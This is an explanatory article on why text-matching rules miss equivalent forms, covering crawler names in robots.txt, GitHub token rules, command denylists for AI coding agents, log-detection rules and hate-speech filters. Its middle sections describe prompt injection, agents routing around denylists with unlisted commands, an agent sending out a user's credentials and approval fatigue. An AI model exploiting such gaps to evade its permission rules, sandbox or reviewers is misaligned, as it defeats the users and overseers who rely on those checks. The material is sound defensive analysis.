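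Listing the right name in robots.txt helps only if the crawler obeys. Liu and colleagues set up websites to test 24 names associated with AI. Crawlers using seven of the names, including ClaudeBot and OpenAI's GPTBot, visited and followed the instructions. ByteDance's Bytespider visited and ignored them. The researchers couldn't test the other 16. Three of those, including Google-Extended, are only settings that site owners can put in robots.txt to control what a company's crawler does, not names of crawlers.

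Many site owners can't edit their robots.txt file directly. Among the eight hosting services most popular with a sample of over 1,100 artists, only the paid version of Wix let customers do so. Squarespace offered a switch that added ten AI crawlers to the file, including "anthropic-ai". A shared list like this can spread an outdated name to many sites, but the hosting company can also correct it for all of them at once.

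A site owner can avoid the problem of new names with an allowlist, naming the few crawlers that may visit and asking all others to stay away. 404 Media reports that some sites have done this, but that it can also shut out search engines, internet archives and academic researchers. To block a crawler rather than ask it to stay away, the owner needs software that refuses its requests. Liu and colleagues found that blocking services offer stronger protection, but that the services' lists of AI crawlers were also incomplete.

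### When a stranger takes over an old name

In the cases so far, something familiar appeared in a form that the rule didn't list. A rule can also fail when a name passes to somebody else, because it still matches the name but admits the wrong person. Cloud services face this risk when they identify trusted software projects by name.

Many companies keep their code on GitHub and use an automatic job there to install each new version on their cloud servers. To avoid storing a password, the job can request a signed token from GitHub that identifies the project it belongs to. The cloud service verifies the signature, compares the token with a stored rule and grants temporary access if they match.

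The token's main field traditionally identifies the project by the names of its owner and its repository, the folder that holds the code. If the account "bluebird-labs" has a repository named "app", the field begins with `repo:bluebird-labs/app`, and the company's cloud rule accepts any token whose main field begins this way.

If the company renames its account from "bluebird-labs" to "kestrel-labs", its next token has the new name and the cloud service rejects it. The developers notice at once and add a rule for "kestrel-labs". If they leave the old rule in place, nothing appears to be wrong. But GitHub lets other people claim abandoned account names, so a stranger could register "bluebird-labs", create a repository called "app" and obtain a genuine GitHub token that matches the old rule.

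GitHub's tokens also include permanent numbers for the repository and its owner's account. An account keeps its number when it is renamed, and anyone who later takes the old name has a different number. The table compares a rule that checks the owner's name with one that checks the owner's number.

| | Rule checks the name | Rule checks the number |
|---|---|---|
| The company, after renaming its account | Refused | Accepted |
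| A stranger who takes the old name | Accepted | Refused |

The number prevents both errors, for the same reason that Microsoft recommends fixed identifiers over the display names of mail labels. The rule must compare the whole number, which the filters in the CodeBreach case did not do. Checking only the repository's number is not enough, because a repository keeps its number when its owner transfers it to someone else, and the rule would still grant the project access under its new owner.

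Account numbers are harder for people to review than names. An administrator can see that "bluebird-labs" is out of date, but would have to look up a number to find out whose it is. A comment beside the number solves this, as long as nobody mistakes the comment for the rule.

### Who knows that two forms are the same?

Rules that use a permanent identity or cover every equivalent form keep working after changes that would break a rule written for one label. Where a permanent identity exists, a rule that uses it is simpler to maintain because the administrator doesn't have to track name changes. This works for GitHub accounts because GitHub assigns each account a number, never reuses it for another account, and confirms it in a signed token. Websites have no comparable identifier to use in robots.txt, where they must refer to each crawler by the name its company chooses.

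Covering every equivalent form requires knowing which forms are equivalent. Kubernetes' API server can identify them because it converts between the versions itself, and Anthropic could do the same for its own crawlers. A firewall usually has no record that an IPv4 address and an IPv6 address belong to the same printer. Czyz and colleagues had to reconstruct such links from public directories, and could do so only for machines listed there.

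Where nobody has that knowledge, protection depends on the default setting. Rye and colleagues recommend that makers of home routers switch on a firewall that drops all uninvited IPv6 connections. Such a firewall covers the printer without a rule that identifies it or lists its other address. It would also block the few people who want to reach a device at home from outside, but they would notice and could add an exception.

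## How often do rules on command text miss an equivalent command?

A rule can check a GitHub account's permanent number, but no such number identifies what a command does. A command is a line of text such as `git push`, which uploads a programmer's changes to a shared copy of a project. Software that decides whether a command may run usually checks this text, but different text can often have the same effect.

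AI coding agents, which let an AI model edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, have made these checks more important. The model may delete a day's work by mistake. It may also follow hostile instructions hidden in a web page or file and send the programmer's passwords to a stranger, an attack called prompt injection.

### Deny, ask and allow

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, checks commands against three lists of rules. A deny rule blocks a command, an ask rule makes it ask the user first, and an allow rule lets the command run without asking. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks the lists in that order and the first match decides, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrow allow rule. In manual mode, Claude Code also asks about commands that match no rule, except for a built-in set of read-only commands.

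An asterisk in a rule stands for any text, so `git log *` covers every command that begins with the words `git log`. The rule `ls *` covers only the program `ls`, but without the space it would also cover `lsof`, a different program. Each prefix rule in OpenAI's Codex sets a decision of allow, prompt or forbid, and Codex applies the strictest decision if several rules match.

A single line can contain several commands. If a programmer has allowed `git add`, the agent shouldn't be able to attach a deletion to it, so both programs split the line and check each part. Codex splits only simple lines. When a line uses variables, redirection or other advanced features, Codex treats it as one command that begins with the name of the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. OpenAI calls this conservative, which is true for allow rules because the line loses its automatic permission. But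 a rule that forbids one of the commands inside the line won't match either.

Claude Code applies deny rules more broadly than allow rules. When a command begins by setting a variable, a deny rule still matches, but an allow rule matches only if Anthropic considers that variable safe. For a link, which lets a user open a file from another folder, a deny rule applies if either the link or the file matches, while an allow rule applies only if both do. Claude Code is therefore more likely to ask or refuse than to give permission when it meets an unfamiliar form.

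Even so, Anthropic warns that a deny rule covers the form its model usually types and "isn't a security boundary around the program". For example, a rule against `git push` misses a push with an option between the two words. Anthropic also calls rules that try to limit a command's arguments "fragile". In one example, a rule that permits downloads from GitHub doesn't match if the address begins with "https" instead of "http".

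Some rules never match anything. Claude Code checks file changes only against rules named "Edit". If a user tries to protect a folder with a rule named "Write", which is the name of one of the agent's tools, Claude Code accepts the rule but never applies it to file changes. At startup it warns users about deny rules for unknown tools, which catches typing errors, but it gives no warning if the name belongs to a tool that Anthropic has removed.

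Allow rules can also miss ordinary commands. *Codex CLI 0.119.0 on Windows* (xoofee, 2026) describes a rule that should have allowed several common `git` commands but didn't match them on Windows. Adding the name of PowerShell, the Windows shell, to the pattern didn't help, and only an exact full command worked. This was one user's test of one version.

### Five ways to rewrite a command

Such gaps are also common in the log-scanning rules that Uetz and colleagues tested. These rules raise an alert instead of blocking a command, but they match text in much the same way.

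The researchers fully evaded 110 of the 292 rules, which came from Sigma, a widely used public collection. Another 19 rules combined several alternative patterns, and they evaded at least one alternative but not all. They suspected gaps in a further 51 but couldn't confirm any, either because they lacked the software involved, mostly malware, or because the analysis would have taken too long.

Twelve of the 292 rules were broken and missed what they were meant to detect even without an evasion. The researchers at least partly evaded 129 of the other 280, or 46%. If all 51 doubtful rules also had gaps, the share would be 64%. These figures count rules with gaps, so they don't measure the share of real attacks that go undetected. The rules date from February 2021, and volunteers continually revise the collection.

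The evasions used five types of edit:

| Type | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Extra characters that the computer ignores | Quotation marks around a word |
| Substitution | An equivalent word or character | An option's full name instead of its one-letter form |
| Omission | Characters that the computer doesn't need | No ".exe" after a program's name |
| Reordering | The order of the arguments | Two options swapped |
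| Recoding | The notation for a value | An internet address written as one large number |

Uetz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to fix the rules by adding every variation, much as nobody can list every way to write "Bluebird".

### Looking for commands that resemble a rule

An analyst can often recognise one of these rewritten commands because most of it is unchanged. Uetz and colleagues built a program called AMIDES that uses this similarity. It runs alongside the ordinary rules, so it can add alerts but can't remove any.

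AMIDES strips quotation marks and similar characters from a command, splits the rest into words, and discards long numbers and very long strings. It gives rare words more weight than common ones. It processes the rules' search terms in the same way, then trains a classifier to separate them from normal activity on the organisation's network. A new command raises an alert if it is more like the rules than like normal activity. AMIDES then lists the ten rules that the command most likely evaded, as a starting point for the analyst.

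This process undoes several of the edits because it removes quotation marks, ignores word order, and can still compare the remaining words when one is replaced. AMIDES learns about attacks from the rules, so an organisation doesn't have to collect examples of real attacks, which are hard to get.

The researchers tested AMIDES with 512 evasions they wrote by hand and four weeks of records from a network with more than 50,000 users. It caught 70% of the evasions, missing about 150, and raised no false alerts. The lack of false alerts is the more impressive result because the network recorded 155 million program starts, or about 5.5 million a day. A false alert rate of just 0.01% would have produced about 550 a day.

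The records came from machines that ran a web browser and a few related programs, such as document viewers, and contained only 266 different program names. Ordinary office computers run more varied software and might cause false alerts. The evasions were edited versions of commands that the rules already matched, so they shared many words with the rules. AMIDES would probably do worse if someone got the same effect with a different program.

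### A different program with the same effect

Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, studied this problem in the denylists that programmers write for AI coding agents. One list on GitHub has six rules to stop an agent from displaying files with ".env" in their names, where programmers often keep passwords. The rules block six common programs for displaying or searching text, but not a standard program for copying files, which can send the copy to the screen, or one for comparing files, which can also display their contents.

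To count such gaps, Chen and Lin needed a definition of "the same effect". They define a rule as a test on the form of a command. It takes the program's name and arguments and returns either a match or no match, and a denylist blocks a command if any of its rules match. They define an operation by its effect on the computer. If s is the state of the files before a command runs and s′ is the state afterwards, the command performs the operation o when

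s′ = o(s)

Two commands are equivalent if they produce the same state, regardless of how they do it. Chen and Lin include screen output in that state, so copying a file to the screen and displaying it are the same operation.

A list blocks an operation fully if it blocks every command that performs it. The list is fragile if it blocks some of those commands but not all. Chen and Lin ignored operations that a list doesn't block at all, since its author may not have wanted to block them. They studied seven operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting and copying files, and changing a file's permissions or owner.

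Their program, ShellSieve, looks for gaps in three steps:

- An AI model reads a command's documentation and suggests arguments that might make it perform one of the seven operations without help from other commands.
- ShellSieve runs the suggestion in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't affect the rest of the computer, and checks what happened. To test reading, it puts a marker in a file and checks whether the marker appears in the output. To test deletion, it checks whether the file is gone.
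- If the suggestion fails, the model receives the error message and can try to correct it, up to five times.

ShellSieve does the same with the commands on a denylist to work out which operations the list blocks, then looks for unlisted commands that perform them. The sandbox test matters because AI models sometimes invent options that don't exist. The model may also miss commands that would work, so Chen and Lin treat their counts as minimums. The evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in AI fees, so an attacker could afford to do the same.

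The paper tests 1,709 denylists (1,731 according to one passage) with 13,332 rules, about eight per list. The lists came from GitHub projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode, an open-source agent. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile.

That range covers seven results, one per operation. For each operation, Chen and Lin took the lists that blocked at least one command for it and calculated the share that missed another command for the same operation. The share ranged from 69.0% to 98.6%. A list that blocks only deletion commands therefore counts only towards the deletion result.

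Projects with more GitHub stars (similar to "likes") sometimes had better lists, but the rate was above 44% for every operation in every group. Only 11 lists came from projects with at least 1,000 stars, so the study is weak evidence about popular projects.

### How many commands are missing?

Chen and Lin also counted the commands an author would have to add to block each operation fully on a standard Debian Linux system.

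| Operation | Average number missing | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 217 | 200–222 |
| Writing | 97 | 5–106 |
| Creating | 98 | 63–180 |
| Deleting | 54 | 38–58 |
| Copying | 39 | 27–40 |
| Changing permissions | 3 | 1–13 |
| Changing owner | 11 | 7–12 |

The average of 217 applies only to reading. To close every gap in a list, for all the operations it blocks, its author would have to add 180 commands on average and 603 at most. The second average is lower because some lists don't try to block reading.

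The counts also give a rough idea of recall. If the list that lacked 222 reading commands blocked just one, there would be 223 in all, and a list that lacked 217 would block six, a recall of about 3%. This figure counts every command equally, but an agent usually displays files with a few popular programs, so the same list would catch a much larger share of the reading commands the agent normally runs.

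How much the gaps matter depends on what the list is for. Chen and Lin assume an attacker who has read the list and can control what the agent types. This is realistic for prompt injection, since many lists are in public projects. But some people who write these lists may only want to stop a well-behaved agent from deleting something by accident, and a rule against the usual deletion command helps with that. Chen and Lin's method would still count such a list as a failed attempt to block all deletion.

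Even a well-behaved agent may try another command after a refusal. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, including ways around restrictions.

Chen and Lin attribute the gaps to two causes. One is list writers' ignorance of less common commands. Commands that fewer Debian users had installed were generally more likely to get past a list, which supports this explanation. The other is versatility, because list writers leave off commands they need for harmless work, even though those commands can also do what they want to prevent. Commands that could perform more than one of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that could perform only one.

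The comparison shows that versatile commands cause more gaps, but it is weaker evidence that authors left them out on purpose. A command that can both read and delete files can get past lists aimed at either action, so it would account for more gaps even if authors had omitted commands at random. Only the authors could say whether the omissions were deliberate, and Chen and Lin didn't interview them.

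Chen and Lin reject a third explanation, that list authors miss commands whose abilities aren't obvious from their main purpose. They found that 40.1% of commands got past a list when a short user guide mentioned the operation, compared with 5.7% when it didn't. But these rates don't show which group has more missed commands. If the guides mentioned the operation for 100 commands and not for 1,000 others, the first group would have 40 missed commands and the second would have 57.

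### Does a person catch what the lists miss?

A gap in a denylist would matter less if a person carefully reviewed every unlisted command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests. Chen and Lin cite this figure as evidence of approval fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they stop reading them. They conclude that the ask list has largely become an allowlist.

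The approval rate alone can't prove this, because even a perfect reviewer approves nearly everything when dangerous commands are rare. The reviewers' recall, the share of dangerous commands they reject, would be better evidence.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how often people reject dangerous commands. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task with an AI agent. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

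An AI classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, since the classifier is part of Claude Code. But the decline over a session is what approval fatigue would produce, and a recall of 13.6% is far too low for human review to make up for gaps in a list.

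In the same announcement, the newer approval rate for individual permissions is 97%, but users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before it starts work. They may read plans more carefully because there are fewer of them, but a plan also contains more to disagree with.

In August 2026, Anthropic began making the classifier the default reviewer for new sessions on several of its subscription plans. The classifier is instructed to judge what an action would do, however the command is written. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, a mistake that a longer list of commands would not have corrected.

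### Is an allowlist enough?

Whoever writes a list of approved commands doesn't need to know about the 223 ways to read a file, because the agent can't run any command that isn't on the list.

But one approved program may be able to do many things. Python, for example, is an interpreter, a program that runs code written in a particular language, so a rule that allows `python` with any arguments allows anything someone can write in Python. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written their own allow rules for shell commands. It says that 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules for interpreters that allowed nearly as much.

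In auto mode, where the classifier reviews commands, Claude Code ignores broad allow rules for programs that can run arbitrary code, because these rules would let the most dangerous commands skip review. This requires a list of such programs, which is another denylist, and Anthropic admits that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". Chen and Lin found that the list omitted a standard text-processing tool, present on every Unix-like system, that can start a shell. If a user had allowed that tool, the agent could run any command through it without review. Chen and Lin reported the gap to Anthropic.

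Narrow rules are safer, but even an exact rule checks only the text of a command. Suppose a user allows only `npm test`, which runs a project's tests. If the agent can edit the tests, the same command may do something different the next time it runs. This is the reverse of representation drift, because the text stays the same while the effect changes.

A short allowlist of exact commands also makes the agent less useful. If Claude Code asks the user about every other command, people get more requests and review them less carefully.

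### Limiting what a command can do

Coding agents can also run commands in a sandbox, like the one in which ShellSieve tests commands. Programs have to go through the operating system to open a file or connect to the internet, so the operating system can block a forbidden action whatever the user or agent typed. Anthropic explains that these limits hold "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests". Making the ".env" files unreadable in the sandbox would block all the reading commands that Chen and Lin found and any they missed.

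By default, Codex runs commands on a programmer's computer in a sandbox, where they normally have no network access and can change files only in the current project and temporary folders, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The text rules decide which commands may run outside these limits. OpenAI lets common harmless commands run outside the sandbox and blocks or reviews certain dangerous ones, according to its *Running Codex safely*. If a rule fails to match a dangerous command, the command normally still has to stay in the sandbox or get approval to leave it.

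A sandbox also reduces approval fatigue, because the agent can run more commands without asking. Anthropic reports that its sandbox cut permission requests by 84%.

In a February 2026 test by Anthropic, a researcher persuaded an employee to give an agent a prompt that looked like ordinary work but included a step to send out the employee's AWS credentials. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and the agent sent the credentials 24 times. A classifier that checks whether an action fits the user's instructions has little basis for flagging this one, because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the agent.

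These limits work only if they are on and strict enough. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and isn't available when Claude Code runs directly on Windows. If the sandbox can't start because some software is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it, unless the user has set Claude Code to exit instead. The sandbox restricts where commands can write but lets them read most of the computer, including files with passwords, unless the user blocks access to those files.

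Users can also list commands that should run outside the sandbox because they don't work inside it, and Anthropic says Claude Code matches these entries against the text of the command. If an entry misses a command, the command just stays in the sandbox, but an entry that is too broad gives commands the user didn't mean to exempt full access to the computer.

Network limits can also permit more than intended. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran in an isolated environment that could contact only approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that instructions in a malicious file could make the agent upload the user's documents to an attacker's account on that service. The upload went through because the service's address was approved. Anthropic now describes each approved address as a "capability grant", because approving it permits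 everything that someone can do there. The company fixed the flaw by also checking which session a request came from.

A sandbox can't block only the unwanted changes in places where the agent is allowed to work. Anthropic warns that an agent with permission to edit a project can still damage its code, and that any network access can let data the agent can read leak out. Text rules are still useful in some of these cases. A programmer who wants to approve every upload can write an ask rule for `git push`, and Claude Code will ask for approval even inside the sandbox, as long as the agent types the command in a form that matches the rule.

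## How much harmful speech gets past automated moderation?

A sandbox can block a forbidden action however someone types the command. Online speech has no equivalent safeguard because an insult does harm through what it means to its readers, so software that filters hateful comments has to judge the text itself.

Twitch, a live video site where viewers comment in a chat window, gives broadcasters an automated moderation tool called AutoMod. According to Twitch, AutoMod uses machine learning to find unwanted messages and holds them until a moderator approves or rejects them. Broadcasters can set its strictness on a five-point scale for each of four categories: disability; misogyny; sexuality and gender; and race, ethnicity and religion. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested how much hate speech AutoMod catches.

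The researchers set up their own isolated channels so that no real viewers would see the abuse. One program posted messages, another recorded the ones that appeared in the chat, and a third recorded the ones AutoMod held and the words that triggered it. Twitch kept banning the test accounts, so the researchers had to create 30.

The researchers ran more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets through all four filters, each at its strictest setting. SBIC contains real social media posts, and the researchers counted a post as hateful only if everyone who had labelled it agreed that it was offensive. DynaHate consists of messages that people wrote to fool hate speech classifiers. ToxiGen was written by an AI model, and the Implicit Hate Corpus was taken from Twitter. Both contain implicit hate, which attacks a group through stereotypes or insinuation, usually without slurs.

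| Dataset | Hateful messages caught | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 6% | 3% |
| All four | 22% | 16% |

AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages overall and 6.8% of those in the two implicit-hate datasets. It let through 94% of the hateful messages in the Implicit Hate Corpus. On DynaHate, it was no more likely to block a hateful message than a harmless one. The overall figure depends on how many messages came from each dataset, so the separate figures are more informative.

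AutoMod caught little more implicit hate at its strictest setting than at its mildest active one, flagging 6.4% of hateful messages from the Implicit Hate Corpus compared with 5.3%. It also seemed to evaluate each message separately, since it blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful posts whether the researchers sent them on their own or mixed with 100 harmless ones.

### Changing one word

To find out why AutoMod missed so much, the researchers took 110 offensive SBIC posts that it had let through and checked that none contained a slur. They then replaced the group's ordinary name in each post with a slur for the same group. When they sent the posts again, Twitch blocked all 110.

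The two versions of each post differed only in the term for the group, so that term must have caused the difference in results. Simply comparing caught posts with missed ones could not have identified the cause, because such posts also differ in length, topic and grammar. A slur does make a post worse, but the originals were already offensive, and a filter that detected their offensive meaning should have blocked both versions at its strictest setting.

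The researchers also tested the reverse. They had the AI model GPT-4o write sentences with each of 50 sensitive words and phrases, in its normal form and in six altered forms.

| Change to the word or phrase | Sentences blocked |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| A spelling that sounds the same | 42% |
| Added spaces | 22% |
| Added punctuation | 20% |
| Several changes at once | 14% |
| Symbols in place of some letters | 4% |
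| Letters in reverse order | 0% |

The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 50 items, but the drop from 100% is too large to be due to chance. AutoMod did better on a few notorious slurs, which it caught in every form except the reversed one. Twitch may have prepared specifically for variants of those words.

AutoMod therefore blocked a post once a slur was added, and usually let a sentence through once a sensitive word was disguised. A word list behaves this way, but so does a trained classifier that relies mostly on a few words, so Twitch's description of AutoMod as machine learning may be accurate.

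Twitch also appears to filter messages with a word list before AutoMod checks them. Some test messages reached neither AutoMod nor the chat, and most of these contained particular slurs, so Shukla and colleagues suspect that a sitewide list removed them. This list may also have stopped some of the 110 altered posts, but a word would still have triggered their removal.

Twitch's hidden list protects some groups more than others. In a test with the race, ethnicity and religion filter switched off, the list accounted for 37.4% of the hate against Black people that Twitch caught, but only 6.1% of the hate against Jews and 8.6% of the hate against Muslims. The researchers attribute the difference largely to one slur that was common among the removed messages.

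### How one cause produces both errors

Twitch's guidelines allow some sensitive words when people clearly use them in an empowering or affectionate way. To test whether AutoMod follows this policy, the researchers chose 20 sensitive phrases that weren't slurs and had GPT-4o write harmless sentences containing them. One was a statement that all LGBTQ people should live freely.

AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at its middle setting and 98.5% at its strictest. The paper's abstract gives only 89.5%, as a maximum. The sentences were written around a sensitive phrase, and AutoMod blocked far fewer of the harmless messages in the four datasets.

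Word filters miss some hateful messages and block some harmless ones because they check for listed words, regardless of what the writer meant. If a filter blocks every message that contains a listed word, its recall is the share of hateful messages that contain one, and its rate of wrongful blocking is the share of harmless messages that contain one.

Suppose a forum receives 1,000 hateful and 9,000 harmless messages, and its filter blocks any message containing a listed word. The listed words occur in 200 of the hateful messages and 50 of the harmless ones, such as posts by people describing abuse they have received. The filter's recall, the share of hateful messages it blocks, is 20%, and 20% of the messages it blocks are harmless. To catch more, the owner adds the word "gay", which occurs in another 100 hateful messages and 400 harmless ones. Recall rises to 30%, but 450 of the 750 blocked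 messages, or 60%, are now harmless. Many of these will be from gay people, whom the owner wanted to protect, talking about their own lives.

The errors on Twitch fit this explanation. Shukla and colleagues used another AI model to look for swear words in the messages that AutoMod had misjudged. The model found none in 89.8% of the hateful messages that AutoMod had missed, but some in nearly 73% of the harmless DynaHate messages that AutoMod had blocked.

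A broadcaster can tell AutoMod to allow a particular word. That would let through the sentence about LGBTQ people, but also abuse that uses the same word. Better filtering was already possible at the time of the audit. When the researchers gave seven language models Twitch's guidelines and asked them to judge 10,000 of the messages, the models did better than AutoMod.

### Five commercial services

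Websites that don't build their own filters can send each comment to a commercial service that scores how likely the comment is to be hateful. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five such services with more than five million queries between March and August 2024. Two of their four datasets, SBIC and ToxiGen, were also used in the Twitch audit, so the results can be compared.

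| Service | SBIC: hate missed | SBIC: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: hate missed | ToxiGen: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitch AutoMod | 81% | 9% | 93% | 2% |
| Amazon | 25% | 13% | 52% | 7% |
| Google | 22% | 50% | 36% | 39% |
| Microsoft | 42% | 32% | 64% | 16% |
| OpenAI | 53% | 9% | 33% or 54% | 6% |
| Perspective (from Google's sister company Jigsaw) | 55% | 22% | 75% | 1% |

The two teams selected and labelled messages differently, so small differences between AutoMod and the other services mean little. One figure for OpenAI is also doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues report that it missed 33% of the hate in ToxiGen, but they also report an accuracy of 70.3%. With equal numbers of hateful and harmless messages, accuracy is

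1 − (share of hate missed + share of harmless messages flagged) / 2

An accuracy of 70.3% with 5.6% of harmless messages flagged implies that OpenAI missed about 54%.

On both datasets, every service caught more hate than AutoMod did. Google's service caught the most in SBIC but also flagged half of the harmless posts. All five did better on Civil Comments, a set of longer comments with explicit hate, where they missed between 2% and 28% of the hate.

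Some of the misses depend on the customer, who chooses a cut-off and acts on comments that score above it. Perspective would score a random hateful ToxiGen message higher than a random harmless one about 83% of the time. But 75% of the hateful messages scored below the cut-off, so it missed them. A lower cut-off would have caught more of them but also flagged more than 1% of the harmless messages.

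To find out which words affected the scores, the researchers changed only the word for a group in nearly 35,000 sentences, for example from a majority to a minority. Sentences about most minorities got higher hate scores than the same sentences about the majority group. Words for gay people had one of the largest effects, raising the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Words for Latin American and Asian people had little effect. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

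A classifier can learn this pattern from its training examples. In HateXplain, another of the four datasets, 85% of the sentences that contained ordinary words for minority groups were labelled as hate speech. A program trained on such examples will treat the name of a group as evidence of hate, just as the film review classifier treated "fun" as evidence of praise. The companies disclose little about their training data, so this explanation is likely but unproven.

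Hartmann and colleagues also read a sample of 1,086 missed messages to find out why each was missed. Depending on the service, implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the misses, and unfamiliar or indirect names for the target group accounted for 8% to 15%. Altered spelling accounted for 3% at most. This finding and the Twitch result can both be true, because Hartmann and colleagues counted altered spellings already in existing datasets, while the Twitch researchers altered words on purpose. If few messages in a dataset contain altered spellings, those spellings will cause few of the misses, even if they fool the service every time.

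Both audits found that filters catch much less hate when it contains no obvious words, and that they block harmless messages that do contain them. Examples include messages that use slurs a group has reclaimed and replies that condemn someone else's abuse. The audits shared two datasets, so they aren't fully independent, but they tested different products and used different experiments to find the cause. AutoMod relied mainly on slurs and swear words, while the commercial services also reacted to the ordinary names of groups.

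### From test messages to live chat

Neither audit measured how much of the hate speech on a real platform gets through. The researchers chose the test messages and the proportion that were hateful, and that proportion strongly affects some of the results. In the Twitch test, 56% of the messages that AutoMod blocked were hateful. Suppose that only 100 of 10,000 messages in a live chat are hateful. If AutoMod still blocked 22% of the hateful messages and 16% of the harmless ones, it would block 22 hateful messages and 1,584 harmless ones. Only about 1% of the blocked messages would then be hateful.

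The true figure is probably better than this, because many of the harmless test messages came from DynaHate, a dataset written to confuse classifiers. Recall could also be higher in live chat if it contains more slurs than the datasets. The Twitch audit also didn't test human moderators, the extra words that broadcasters can block, or a feature that learns from moderators' decisions, all of which could catch messages that AutoMod misses.

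The results may also be out of date. The Twitch tests ended in January 2025, and the researchers told Twitch about the problems before publishing. Hartmann and colleagues ran their first two experiments twice, a few months apart, and got consistent results, but they call their findings a snapshot. Three of the five services didn't disclose the date of their current model, so a customer might not know when the version it tested has been replaced.

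Both teams could only send messages and record the results. By swapping a word, they could tell whether it affected the decision, but not whether the provider had put it on a list or the model had learned it from examples. The provider would need to know which, because it can delete a list entry in a minute but may have to retrain the model to change what it learned.

### What happened after Instagram banned some tags

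The audits tested each filter against a fixed set of messages, but people change how they write once a filter starts blocking them. In 2012, Instagram restricted some hashtags used to share posts promoting eating disorders. Users could still add the banned tags to their posts, but searches for them returned no results. Other tags remained searchable with a warning and links to help.

In *Thyghgapp* (2016), Chancellor, Pater and colleagues examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 to study how this community reacted, according to a summary from their university, Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016). People largely stopped using the banned tags and switched to new ones that differed by a letter or two. The 17 restricted tags had an average of 40 variants each, or about 680 in all, and one tag had 107.

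Posts with the new tags received 15% to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the banned originals. They also mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the wider community. Anyone who counted only posts with the banned tags would have missed these posts and concluded that the ban was working.

These comparisons are not enough to establish the university's headline claim that banning words made things worse. The people who learned the new tags may have been the most committed members, who would have posted more disturbing content and attracted more responses even without a ban. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a similar community whose tags Instagram had left alone. The results do show that the ban failed to stop people from finding one another. One researcher also pointed out that a search that had once brought up only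 the intended tag now brought up dozens of similar ones.

In *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) studied over two million Instagram posts from the same kind of community and found that altered spellings became more frequent over time. They regard unusual spelling as one way a community builds solidarity and sets itself apart from outsiders. If so, people may keep using a variant because it marks them as members, even when they no longer need it to avoid a filter.

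*Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) reports that people in pro-eating disorder communities still use altered spellings on video platforms, but now combine them with images and sounds that only members understand. For example, pictures of certain animals stand for frailty. A text-only filter can't detect these images and sounds, and the animals are harmless in most other videos.

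The Georgia Tech researchers suggested leaving the tags searchable but adding links to organisations that can help. This would give users less reason to invent new tags, and Instagram could still find the people it wanted to reach.

### Coded words that aren't misspellings

Changing a letter is only one way to disguise a word. Social media users have also developed a vocabulary, known as algospeak, to get past automated moderation. *Stronger Together* (2025) gives the examples of "unalive" for "kill" or "die" and "opposite of love" for "hate", neither of which is spelled like the word it replaces.

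For *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky and had two trained people mark every coded expression. They found 1,737 and sorted them into 11 kinds. About 900 of the posts contained at least one. Changes to individual letters or characters appeared in 151 of these posts, about one in six, so a filter that converts look-alike characters back to normal letters would not help with most of them. Words that sound like the original appeared in 331, abbreviations in 240, indirect descriptions in 135, and ordinary words or phrases with a new meaning in 128. About 15% of the expressions combined more than one kind.

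These numbers don't measure how common coded language is, because the researchers deliberately included many posts with terms known from earlier studies. They also don't measure how much harmful content escapes moderation. People also use codes to keep filters from hiding posts about their own illness, sexuality or experience of abuse, so detecting a code isn't enough to determine whether a post is harmful.

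The study also tested how well programs recognise unfamiliar codes. The researchers trained two simple classifiers, one on words and one on short strings of letters, then tested them on posts collected with different keywords from those in the training examples. Both were right about 68% of the time, only a modest improvement on the 55% that a program would score by labelling every post "not coded".

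Language models did better. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 78.5% of the time with a basic instruction and four examples, and 84.3% of the time when the researchers added a description of the 11 kinds of code. These descriptions explain how people build codes, so they can help with a word nobody has listed. With the descriptions, the model still found only 62% of the individual coded expressions, up from 48%, and the share of its findings that were correct fell from 79% to 71%. The researchers advise against removing posts automatically on this basis.

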